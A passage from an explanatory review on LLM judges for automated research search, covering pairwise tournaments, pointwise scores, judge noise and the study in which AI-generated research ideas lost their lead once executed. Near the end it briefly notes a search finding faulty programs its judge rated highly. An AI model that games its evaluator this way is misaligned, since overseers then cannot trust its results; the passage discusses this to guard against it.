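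Showing the judges a few similar past changes and whether each had worked raised late accuracy to 83.5 percent. Their verdicts were consistent on 77 percent of pairs. Full histories and summaries helped less. An open-ended search that gets occasional experimental results could use the same approach, but it has to keep some of those results out of the judge's prompt, because a result in the prompt no longer counts as an external check.

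Ji and Ding then used the matches in live searches, each with 100 training runs. On a small language model, the average improvement was 7.1 percent when proposing one change at a time, 6.9 percent when proposing several and running the first, 8.4 percent when running the winner of the matches, and 10.7 percent when also using the record of past outcomes. Choosing by matches instead of running the first proposal therefore added 1.5 points, over five repetitions. These searches kept a change only if the training run confirmed it, so a bad verdict wasted just one run, whereas a search without that test would build on the bad choice.

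### When researchers carried out the ideas

For most research ideas, the external check takes months of work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran this check in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, giving each of 43 researchers one randomly chosen idea about how to prompt language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), that system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament.

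The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written the idea. Other experts had already scored the ideas on paper in an earlier study:

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
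| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas went from leading on all four measures before the work to trailing on all four afterward. The final differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant on every measure. In most cases, scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated.

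The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One called an idea exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a clear improvement. The second group could see whether the experiments showed one, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Six AI ideas had proposed human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time. Excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

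This is a warning about the fourth check, because human experts who didn't know the tournament's ranking agreed that the AI ideas it had picked were good. If a ranking and its reviewers both favour ideas that read well, they can both be wrong in the same way. The human ideas had not been selected from thousands, which may be partly why they held up better. Si and colleagues didn't carry out any low-ranked ideas for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether the tournament improved on a random choice from the same system. It also covers only one kind of research and a model that is now old.

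### Which of these problems pointwise scores share

A candidate's pointwise score doesn't depend on the rest of the pool, so the mean score can rise when the candidates improve. Rescoring a few old candidates shows whether the judge's standard has changed. Once most candidates reach the top of the scale, their scores can't show further progress, though matches might still detect it.

Lucky winners are just as common when candidates are scored individually as when they play matches. With the noise of 0.6 points that Yagubyan measured, the best of 20 equally good candidates would score about 1.1 points too high on a scale from 1 to 10. Averaging four scores per candidate would halve that error. As with matches, the remedy is to score the leader again and ignore the scores that made it the leader.

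Pointwise scoring does not prevent a search from finding bad candidates that its judge rates highly, since the judges that approved Gozel's faulty programs scored them one at a time. Matches may favor confident or wordy writing somewhat more, as Tripathi and colleagues found. But a judge that misinterprets the task will misdirect the search in either format, so the second judge and the external check are as necessary for pointwise scores as for matches.
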